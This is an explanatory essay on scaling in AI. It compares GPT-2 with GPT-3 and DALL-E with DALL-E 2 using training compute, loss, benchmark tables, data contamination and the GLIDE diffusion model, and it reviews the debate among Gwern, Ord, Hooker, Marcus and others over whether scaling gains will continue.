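# From GPT-2 to GPT-3 and DALL-E to DALL-E 2: the evidence for scaling, and whether its gains will continue

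## The four models and what is claimed from them

GPT-2, GPT-3, DALL-E and DALL-E 2 are AI models that the American company OpenAI released between 2019 and 2022. The first two are language models, and the other two generate images. In each pair, the later model came out a little over a year after the earlier one and did far better. Many people concluded from this that AI improves when developers give it more computing power and data, and that it would keep improving as long as they supplied more of both.

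OpenAI announced GPT-2, which continues text that a user gives it, in February 2019. GPT-3, described in an OpenAI paper of 28 May 2020, also continues text, but it can pick up a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt. DALL-E followed on 5 January 2021 and makes pictures from written descriptions. Zbigatron's *The Incredible Power of GPT-3 by OpenAI* (2021) introduced it as a version of GPT-3. DALL-E 2, which appeared in April 2022, also makes pictures from descriptions, but it uses a different method, starting from random noise and refining it step by step until it matches the description.

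### How the claim arose

In the 2022 retrospective *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, an early advocate of scaling, recalled that many researchers initially scoffed at the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, but scores on standard tests had risen only moderately. Opinion changed once people could try the model themselves.

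By 2022 it was common to link progress in AI to the size of models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) credited the arrival of GPT-3 and similar models to larger amounts of data, computing power and parameters. In *Do What I Mean*, Alex Irpan (2022) reviewed that spring's language models and found no sign of a plateau. He then turned to DALL-E 2, but warned that progress in image generation might make the field look more advanced than it was. In August the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2022), in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, reported that DALL-E 2's pictures were four times as detailed as those of the year-old DALL-E. He described DALL-E 2 and GPT-3 as part of one wave of progress, which he credited to new techniques as well as to hardware for very large models.

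The blogger Scott Alexander went further and bet money on the idea. In January 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, had published a set of simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. For example, when asked to add one trophy to two, it answered five. In June 2022, Alexander tried nine of those prompts on a newer OpenAI model and, as he reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, counted between five and seven correct answers. From this, he guessed that a much larger but otherwise similar successor from OpenAI would likewise correct DALL-E's mistakes. His test is weaker evidence for scaling than it looks, because he used an advanced version of GPT-3 rather than the 2020 model, and OpenAI may have changed more than the scale between the two.

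### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* estimates that one English word is roughly 1.4 tokens.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model, which at every point assigns a probability to each token that might come next. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model. Everything the developer does to the base model afterwards is called post-training. This can include fine-tuning on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm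 adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.

Loss measures how well the model predicts. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose the model gave the correct next token a probability of 1/4. Its loss on that token is

−ln(1/4) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

If the model had given the token a probability of 1/2, the loss would have been ln 2, or about 0.69, and with a probability of 1 it would have been zero. A model's loss is the average over a large body of text that it did not see in training. For example, two tokens with losses of 1.39 and 0.69 have an average loss of about 1.04. Some writers call this average "log-perplexity". Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, which means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as that of an even choice among four tokens.

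Losses are comparable only if the models were tested on the same text and split it into tokens in the same way, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* points out. The loss cannot fall to zero, because no predictor could know exactly what a person will write next. Nobody knows how low it can go, as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post from November 2026.

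Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives it closely enough for models like GPT-3, which use all their parameters on every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six has a plain origin. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each of them. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, or something over 200 billion words, so

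6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written soon after GPT-3 appeared, gives the model's training compute in a larger unit, as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so this is the same total of 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

The rule also shows that a developer who doubles the compute can double the parameters, double the text, or raise both by about 40%. Irpan's case against a plateau rested partly on this choice. He cited an estimate that a model with 140 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens with the same compute as PaLM, a large Google model of 2022, would perform as well as PaLM. That left room for improvement without a change of design, provided someone could collect the text.

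### Three claims in one

People who cite the four models as proof of scaling usually make three claims together, though any one could be true without the others.

One claim is that greater scale produced the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from DALL-E to DALL-E 2. The answer may differ between the two pairs, because OpenAI kept much the same design for GPT-3 but changed the method for DALL-E 2. Although Gwern believes strongly in scale, he listed the rise of diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes DALL-E 2, among the developments that no one had expected.

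Another claim is that loss falls by a predictable amount as parameters, data and compute grow. Researchers call the formulas fitted to this relationship scaling laws. The claim is about whole families of models and doesn't depend on the four releases.

The last claim is a forecast that the gains will continue. For it to come true, the formula must be reliable, developers must be able to find and pay for the next increase in scale, and the lower loss must still bring abilities that people want.

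### Four positions

The people who argue over the forecast fall roughly into four camps, although some of them belong in more than one.

Gwern and Pachocki hold that larger scale will keep improving models. Gwern's scaling hypothesis is that intelligence results when simple neural units and learning algorithms are applied to varied experience at a large enough scale, so networks will become more intelligent as computing resources grow. He admitted that he had expected the gains to tail off before models reached GPT-3's size. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, measured as lower loss. He expects more such abilities as OpenAI's log-perplexity on its own internal code falls from about 0.76, the level at which a model began to produce striking results in mathematics, to around 0.7 or just below. He credits research as much as compute for the recent fall.

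Sara Hooker and Toby Ord hold that returns are diminishing. Hooker, who worked at Google Brain and led research at Cohere before founding Adaption Labs, told The Indian Express in *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* that "just making the model bigger is done", though she still sees good returns from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when a model answers. Ord, a philosopher, argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling curves are smooth and long-lasting but describe very poor scaling, since halving the loss took about a million times as much compute. He told 80,000 Hours that halving it again would take another million-fold increase, and that the halving after that is probably out of reach.

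A third view is that the inputs to scaling will run short. Studies comparing the amount of usable text that people have written with the amount each generation of models takes in support this view, because the amount models take in has been growing much faster. Chips and electricity may also run short. Marcus warned in 2022 that the world might not have enough compute to take scaling as far as it could go, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported a 2025 estimate that training a model a hundred times larger than its predecessor would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

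Marcus and Yann LeCun hold that AI needs something other than scale. Marcus called GPT-2 a test of whether a system with no built-in knowledge of language could acquire understanding from text alone, and judged that it had failed. He later granted that GPT-3 was the better model, as Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes him, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered "Probably so". LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes this remark and describes his alternative, which is systems that learn an abstract model of the world from what they observe, and then from the consequences of their own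 actions.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was perhaps the most influential believer in scaling, has moved towards the view that AI needs something else. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* recounts that in late 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He later described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and said that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He doesn't go as far as Marcus, since he still sees a need for large amounts of computing power. Obsolete adds that Sutskever's new company has much less money than its rivals, which gives him a reason to favour this view. Others in the debate also have interests at stake. Hooker and LeCun both run companies that are building alternatives, and Pachocki's employer has spent enormous sums on the expectation that scaling will pay off.

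Some of the disagreement is smaller than the slogans suggest, since Gwern and Ord rely on the same scaling curves. Gwern's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* reserves the phrase for results worse than the known scaling laws predict. By that standard Ord's argument reveals no shortfall, because the laws always predicted that large increases in compute would bring small reductions in loss. Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive and that the practical value of better models may grow much faster than their accuracy. He and Gwern disagree about whether the next reduction in loss will be worth its cost. Hooker's dispute with the leaders of the large laboratories is partly about what developers will do. She doubts that anyone will make a model four times larger within a year, even if pretraining still brings gains.

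Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) also points to small recent models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that outperform older ones with more than 170 billion parameters. This is strong evidence against using parameter count to measure progress, but weaker evidence against using compute, because a developer can train a small model on far more text, and estimated training compute rises with the number of tokens just as it does with the number of parameters.

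### What each kind of evidence can settle

Comparing two releases shows how much changed and can suggest a cause, but developers rarely change only the scale between one product and the next. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers have to train many models that differ only in size, data or compute. These experiments bear directly on the claims about cause and regularity, but they cover only the scales reached so far and don't show how much text or electricity will be available in 2030. The forecast therefore needs separate evidence from the record of later and larger models, estimates of the remaining supplies, and predictions written down before the results were known.

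Even an exact prediction of a model's loss would not fully predict its abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that error falls with compute along a particular curve, from a strong version, that new abilities emerge as error falls. They argue that experiments could refute the weak version but not the strong one, because its proponents do not specify which abilities will appear or when. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes a similar distinction on practical grounds. Scaling laws reliably predict a model's loss, but loss is a poor guide to performance on any particular task. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although still larger models later reversed some of those results.

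## GPT-2 and GPT-3 compared

The case for building ever larger language models relies heavily on the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* argued that enthusiasts expect the next, larger model to be more intelligent because GPT-3 was clearly more capable than GPT-2. The strength of this evidence depends on what else OpenAI changed between the two models.

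### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's researchers presented GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) and GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2019 | 28 May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Context (the most text it can take in at once) | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
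| Training text | about 40 GB | about 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus books, Wikipedia and other pages |
| Tokens processed in training | not published | 300 billion |
| Training compute | not published; at most about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each pass over the text (estimate) | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |

The estimate for GPT-2 comes from a detail in the later paper. Brown and colleagues put an expanded version of GPT-2's training text at 19 billion tokens, so the original must have been smaller. By the usual rule for training compute, one pass over it took no more than

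6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The number of passes is unknown. If OpenAI made twenty, GPT-3 still took at least 90 times as much compute as GPT-2.

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2. Both models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets the calculation for one token draw on the tokens before it. GPT-3 splits text into tokens in the same way as GPT-2 and was trained on the same task, predicting the next token. The one change to the architecture was that some of GPT-3's layers use sparse attention, which covers only a band of nearby tokens and so saves computation. GPT-3's longer context gave users room to put more worked examples in a prompt.

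The training text changed more. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit, keeping only links that other users had rated well. It left out Wikipedia and most non-English text. GPT-3's largest source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that the GPT-2 team had avoided because of its poor quality. OpenAI kept the pages that most resembled a set of well-written texts, removed near-duplicates, and added books, Wikipedia and a larger version of the Reddit collection. It used the sources it considered better more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. About 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were not in English.

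GPT-3 was therefore close to a plain enlargement of GPT-2, but the new mix of text could have raised some scores by itself.

### Tests that both models took

A zero-shot test gives the model a task with no examples, while a few-shot test puts some worked examples in the prompt. Neither test changes the model's parameters. F1 and BLEU, two of the measures below, score how closely the model's words match a reference answer, and higher is better.

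| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, predicting text (perplexity; lower is better) | 35.76 | 20.50 | not tested |
| LAMBADA, supplying the last word of a passage | 52.66%, or 63.24% with a word filter | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| CoQA, questions about a passage (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Winograd schemas, working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
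| Natural Questions, general knowledge | 4.1%, with examples | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 11.5, with examples | 21.2 | 39.2 |

The Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, gives the cleanest comparison of prediction because it predates the modern internet and so is unlikely to have been in the training data. Converted to loss, these perplexities are about 3.58 per word for GPT-2 and 3.02 for GPT-3, a fall of 0.56. Radford and colleagues also tested smaller versions of GPT-2. Going from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion, a 13-fold increase, lowered the loss on the same test by 0.61. The increase of more than 100 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3 therefore lowered the loss by slightly less, even though GPT-3 also had more text to learn from. This is only one small test, but the result fits Ord's argument about poor returns.

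On LAMBADA, the size of the gain depends on which GPT-2 score is used. Many of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could sensibly continue the sentence but not end it. Filtering out common words of this kind raised its accuracy by more than ten points with no change to the model. GPT-3's zero-shot score is 24 points above GPT-2's unfiltered score but only 13 above the filtered one.

The gains in translation and general knowledge are the hardest to attribute to size. GPT-2's training text contained only about 10 MB of French, and OpenAI deliberately included more foreign-language text for GPT-3. Natural Questions often tests fine details found on Wikipedia. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia several times over, while GPT-2 saw its text only where other websites repeated it.

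Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of how different the models were to use. Gwern's *GPT-3*, a collection of the model's writing with advice on prompts, reports how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing. He had to read between 50 and 100 from a copy of GPT-2 that he had fine-tuned on poetry, but only about five from GPT-3, which he could not fine-tune, once he had a good prompt. This is one enthusiast's judgement, and he knew which model had written each poem, but the difference is large.

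### Eight models trained on the same text

The GPT-3 paper contains a better experiment than the comparison with GPT-2. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3. All eight had the same context length, and each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources.

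Because the number of tokens was fixed, training compute rose in proportion to the parameters, and the largest model took 1,400 times as much as the smallest. The series therefore isolates the combined effect of parameters and compute. It cannot show what more or better text would have done, or whether GPT-3 had enough text for its size. The researchers adjusted some training settings for each model, such as how much text it processed between updates to its parameters, but larger models need different settings to train well.

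The loss fell smoothly across the series, close to the curve that earlier scaling research had predicted. Brown and colleagues also averaged the models' accuracy over 42 benchmarks. The zero-shot average rose steadily with size and the few-shot average rose faster, so adding examples helped the largest models most. They cautioned that the average was a rough guide and not a rigorous benchmark, since it mixes very different tasks.

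"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, called the use of examples in a prompt "in-context learning". Web pages often contain repeated patterns, such as a list of words with their translations. A model that works out the pattern will predict the rest of the list better, so pretraining rewards this ability even though nobody sets out to teach it. A user can then use this ability by writing a prompt as such a list.

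Few-shot scores probably rose faster because larger models know more and are also better at working out from the examples what the user wants. The second effect is visible on LAMBADA, where the few-shot prompt presented each passage with a blank at the end, followed by the missing word. This indicated that the answer had to be a single word that completed the passage. The format raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. A single example did not help any of the models, perhaps because they needed several to recognise the pattern.

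Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Their best evidence for learning came from puzzles that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. In one, the model had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space had been inserted between each of its letters. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with up to a hundred. However, a low zero-shot score may also mean that the model could not tell from the instruction what the task was. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) argued that examples often serve to locate a task the model has already learned, and showed that well-written zero-shot prompts can beat few-shot ones. If so, part of the gap between GPT-3's zero-shot and few-shot scores came from the wording of OpenAI's zero-shot prompts. Even so, the larger models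 made better use of the same examples.

The most striking difference between two model sizes was in arithmetic. The researchers generated 2,000 problems of each type and required an exact answer. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems only about half the time and scored below 10% on every other type. GPT-3's accuracy dropped to about 25% with four digits and below 10% with five.

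Memorised answers can't account for much of this. The researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions, and found only 17 of the additions and two of the subtractions. GPT-3 also made calculation mistakes, such as failing to carry a one. The size of the jump is harder to interpret because GPT-3 is more than 13 times as large as the next largest model in the series, while most of the others are two or three times as large as the one before. With no models in between, a steady improvement would look sudden, and scoring only exact answers can make it look even more sudden.

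People also got worse at spotting machine-written news articles as the models grew. For each model, the researchers showed about 80 Americans a mix of real and generated articles, each around 200 words long. Participants judged correctly 76% of the time with the smallest model's articles, 55% with the 13-billion-parameter model's and 52% with GPT-3's, where guessing would give 50%. The decline was uneven, and the test did not measure whether the articles were true.

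### Where greater size helped little

On some tests, the models barely improved until the largest size, or didn't improve much even then. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the items were chosen because language models tended to get them wrong. The seven smaller models scored about 33%, the same as guessing. GPT-3 did better on the hardest round, closing almost half the gap between guessing and the best known result.

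On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with examples in the prompt, when guessing would give 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the question, none of which worked well, and suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. BERT-Large, an older model with about 300 million parameters, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning on the task. GPT-3 still had the higher average on SuperGLUE, the set of eight language tests that includes WiC, with 71.8 to BERT-Large's 69.0. The best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0.

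Larger models did only slightly better on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, although GPT-3 still set a record on it. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word. That task is difficult for models of this design, which receive text as tokens rather than separate letters.

### Test questions in the training data

If a test's questions and answers appear in a model's web training data, the model may score well by memorizing them. OpenAI tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug in its filtering program left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers instead measured how much the remaining overlaps affected the results. They found little effect on most tests, marked doubtful results such as those for PIQA and Winograd with an asterisk, and left out several tests. These included the Wikipedia-based prediction tests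 used to evaluate GPT-2, because their text was in GPT-3's training data. A significant minority of LAMBADA was also in the training data, but the researchers judged the effect of this overlap negligible.

The GPT-2 team had run a similar check. Excluding every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain between the two models. They are still a concern when comparing the eight GPT-3 models. All eight were trained on the same text, but a larger model can memorise more of it, so some of the improvement with size on an affected test could come from better recall of the answers. This is less of a concern for the arithmetic results, because the researchers made up the problems themselves.

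### The dispute over failed prompts

In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model wrote fluently but understood very little. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague who had it ran their tests. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. The person sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

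Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* gives the full results, including variants of this example. When the extra ingredient was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis counted those answers as successes. But if GPT-3 ends the story badly whatever the ingredient, those answers are poor evidence that it can tell which drinks are dangerous.

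Another possible explanation for the failure is that GPT-3 had learned the relevant facts about grape juice but produced the wrong kind of story. It was trained to continue text plausibly, and a passage about someone who can't smell what they are drinking sounds like the start of a poisoning story. In one run, GPT-3 added a moral about making sure you know what you drink.

Gwern generally answers such examples in a similar way. A bad result may come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor settings, so it does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. In his words, "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." He reported that GPT-3 could exceed 70% on WiC with a better prompt, and that its arithmetic improved greatly when the numbers contained commas, because of how the model splits text into tokens.

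Other tests support part of this. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that the format of the prompt, the choice of examples and even their order could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best known results. The model was biased towards answers that were common in its training data or that came near the end of the prompt. HyperWrite's *Word in Context* reports above-chance results on WiC from having the original GPT-3 write out intermediate steps, though this is a vendor's own test and its prompts were elaborate. OpenAI's score of 49.4% therefore understated what GPT-3 could do.

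Marcus and Davis had anticipated the argument. They showed that GPT-3 called the grape juice mixture safe when they introduced the story as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers to choose from. They objected that a user can't know beforehand which wording will work. Rewriting the prompt until the model gives the right answer only works for a user who already knows that answer. A single success like the one in their example also proves little, since a model that guessed between two answers would be right half the time.

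Gwern's reply refutes the claim that GPT-3 lacked an ability altogether if the improved prompt works on many new questions, not just the one that led to the complaint. His figure for WiC is evidence of this kind. His reply does not show that GPT-3 was reliable, however. Zhao and colleagues found that merely reordering the examples could ruin the results, which is further evidence that it was unreliable.

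Neither side's collection of prompts measures how much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2. Marcus and Davis wrote that "Too little has changed", but they designed their prompts to be difficult. They also discarded those that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, answered reasonably. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in the 157 tests they published, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They also said that a hundredfold increase in data had brought only limited progress, but the number of parameters grew by that much, and the text grew by less.

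The opposite bias affects *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reports how GPT-3 did on prompts Marcus had used against GPT-2. GPT-3 handled all of them well, and the post credits Gwern with a more thorough test that gave the same result. But Marcus had chosen those prompts because GPT-2 failed them, so almost any different model of similar ability would have done better on them. The eight-model series avoids both problems because the researchers gave every model the same tests and did not drop questions based on which model had failed them.

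## DALL-E and DALL-E 2 compared

OpenAI trained eight GPT-3 models of different sizes on the same text, but the papers on DALL-E and DALL-E 2 include no comparable series. In December 2021, between the two releases, OpenAI described another image generator, GLIDE, which uses diffusion, as DALL-E 2 does, but took about as much compute to train as DALL-E. Comparing GLIDE with DALL-E can therefore separate much of the effect of the new method from the effect of scale.

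### How DALL-E works

Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, treated a picture as a kind of text. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, too many for a transformer to predict one at a time. They therefore trained a compressor that reduces each image to a 32 by 32 grid of codes. Each code is one of 8,192 entries in a learned codebook, which works like a vocabulary of small visual patterns. A decoder turns the 1,024 codes back into an image, though it sometimes loses fine detail such as the texture of fur or writing on a shopfront.

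The researchers then placed the caption's tokens before the image codes and trained a transformer with 12 billion parameters to predict the whole sequence, much as GPT-3 predicts text. To make a picture, DALL-E takes a caption and assigns a probability to every possible first code. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats this for each remaining code until the grid is full.

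For most of their results, the researchers generated 512 pictures per caption and used another OpenAI model, CLIP, to select the best. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image's embedding is closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. How well a caption fits a picture can then be scored by how close their embeddings are.

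DALL-E's training data consisted of 250 million images with captions from the internet. The training run made 430,000 updates with 1,024 pairs each, or about 440 million examples, which is less than two passes over the data. Each example has 1,280 positions, 256 for text and 1,024 for image codes, so the total is about 5.6 × 10¹¹ tokens. The usual rule for training compute gives

6 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP,

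or about an eighth of the compute for GPT-3.

"Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation" (Ramesh et al., 2021) presented DALL-E as evidence for the benefits of scale. Researchers had mostly trained earlier image generators on small datasets, and the OpenAI team asked whether dataset and model size were limiting progress. Five raters compared each DALL-E image with one from DF-GAN, an earlier system, and the majority judged DALL-E's more realistic 90% of the time. The paper concluded that scale "may be a useful driver for progress on this task". But DF-GAN also used a different method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

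### GLIDE: a new method at similar compute

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, dropped the codes and used diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the image remains visible. The network receives the noisy image and the caption and estimates the noise. Its loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

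loss = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, caption)‖²,

where ε is the noise that the program added, ε̂ is the network's estimate and xₜ is the image after t steps of added noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats this 150 to 250 times. The whole picture takes shape gradually, whereas DALL-E cannot go back and change a code once the program has picked it.

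GLIDE's main model has 3.5 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of which process the caption. It generates a 64 by 64 pixel image, which a second diffusion model with 1.5 billion parameters enlarges to 256 by 256.

GLIDE also relies on a technique called classifier-free guidance. After the main training run, the researchers continued training with a blank in place of one caption in five, so that the network could also estimate noise without a caption. When GLIDE makes a picture, the network produces both estimates and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

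guided estimate = ε̂(blank) + s × [ε̂(caption) − ε̂(blank)].

With s = 1, this is the ordinary estimate. With s = 3, which worked best for the large model, the program moves three times as far in the direction the caption suggests. The pictures fit the caption better and look more realistic, but they also become more alike.

Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE on the same dataset as DALL-E and described its total training compute as "roughly equal" to DALL-E's. They gave no figure in FLOP, so the comparison depends on their statement. They also used the compute differently, training a main model with less than a third of DALL-E's parameters on 5.1 billion examples, or about 20 passes over the data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better balance between model size and training length.

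Human raters preferred GLIDE by a wide margin. For each comparison, the researchers collected 1,000 judgements and counted a tie as half a win.

| Conditions | GLIDE preferred for realism | GLIDE preferred for matching the caption |
|---|---|---|
| No selection of images for either system | 84% | 80% |
| CLIP selected DALL-E's best images | 87% | 69% |
| CLIP selected DALL-E's best images, and GLIDE's went through DALL-E's compressor | 66% | 61% |

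These figures use the randomness setting that gave DALL-E its better results. The last row is the most informative because it accounts for blur, which DALL-E's compressor adds to images and which people may dislike. When the researchers blurred GLIDE's images in the same way, its lead in realism shrank considerably but did not disappear, so the detail lost in DALL-E's compression explains only part of GLIDE's advantage. DALL-E also had more compute for each picture in that row, since GLIDE had no selection step.

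Nichol and colleagues tested whether training such a large model was worthwhile by comparing it with a 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE. They expressed the raters' preferences as Elo scores, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Model | Realism | Matching the caption |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters, no guidance | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million parameters, guidance | 28.2 | 70.9 |
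| 3.5 billion parameters, no guidance | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion parameters, guidance | 133.0 | 140.5 |

Without guidance, the larger model scored 108 points higher than the small one for realism and 109 higher for matching the caption. Adding guidance to the small model raised its scores by 160 and 207. The small model with guidance therefore beat the unguided larger model, which was almost twelve times its size. Size still helped, and the larger model with guidance got the best results. Guidance requires the network to make two estimates at each step, but it needs only a modest amount of extra training.

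### How DALL-E 2 works

DALL-E 2 adds a stage in front of a model like GLIDE. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, call the system unCLIP because it runs CLIP's image encoder in reverse. It makes a picture in four steps:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, called the prior, takes the caption and its embedding and generates an image embedding to match. It generates two and keeps the one that fits the caption better.
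3. The decoder, a modified GLIDE with 3.5 billion parameters, turns the image embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.
4. A model with 700 million parameters enlarges the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, and another with 300 million enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024.

The prior is useful because many different pictures can fit one caption. It produces one general design for the picture, and the decoder then fills in the details. To test the prior, the researchers built small versions of the system with and without it. Raters preferred the version with a prior 57% of the time for realism and 53% for matching the caption, which is a modest benefit.

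CLIP trained on about 650 million images, a mixture of its original dataset and DALL-E's. The prior, the decoder and the enlarging models used only DALL-E's 250 million, because adding CLIP's noisier data made the pictures worse in early tests. The decoder went through about 1.6 billion examples, a third as many as GLIDE's main model. OpenAI did not report the total compute used to train all of DALL-E 2's components.

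### How much came from the method

To compare image generators automatically, researchers often use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A program passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network, which describes each image with a list of numbers. The program then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

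A lower FID score means the generated images, as a group, are closer to the real ones. FID does not measure whether each image fits its caption. The scores below are for 256-by-256 images generated from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

| | DALL-E | GLIDE | DALL-E 2, research version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 billion | 3.5 billion, plus 1.5 billion for enlarging | 4.5 billion, plus 1 billion for enlarging, and CLIP |
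| Training pairs for the generator | 250 million | the same | the same |
| Examples processed by the main image model | 0.44 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Training compute | about 4 × 10²² FLOP (estimate) | roughly equal to DALL-E's | not published |
| Largest image, in pixels | 256 × 256 | 256 × 256 | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| FID on MS-COCO | about 28 | 12.24 | 10.39 |

On these figures, GLIDE had already achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement from DALL-E to DALL-E 2. However, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) lists a different score for DALL-E, 17.89. That would make the total improvement much smaller, but GLIDE would still account for three-quarters of it. Overlap between the test images and the training data cannot explain the result. When OpenAI removed test images that resembled training images,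 GLIDE's score rose only to 12.89 and DALL-E 2's to 10.87.

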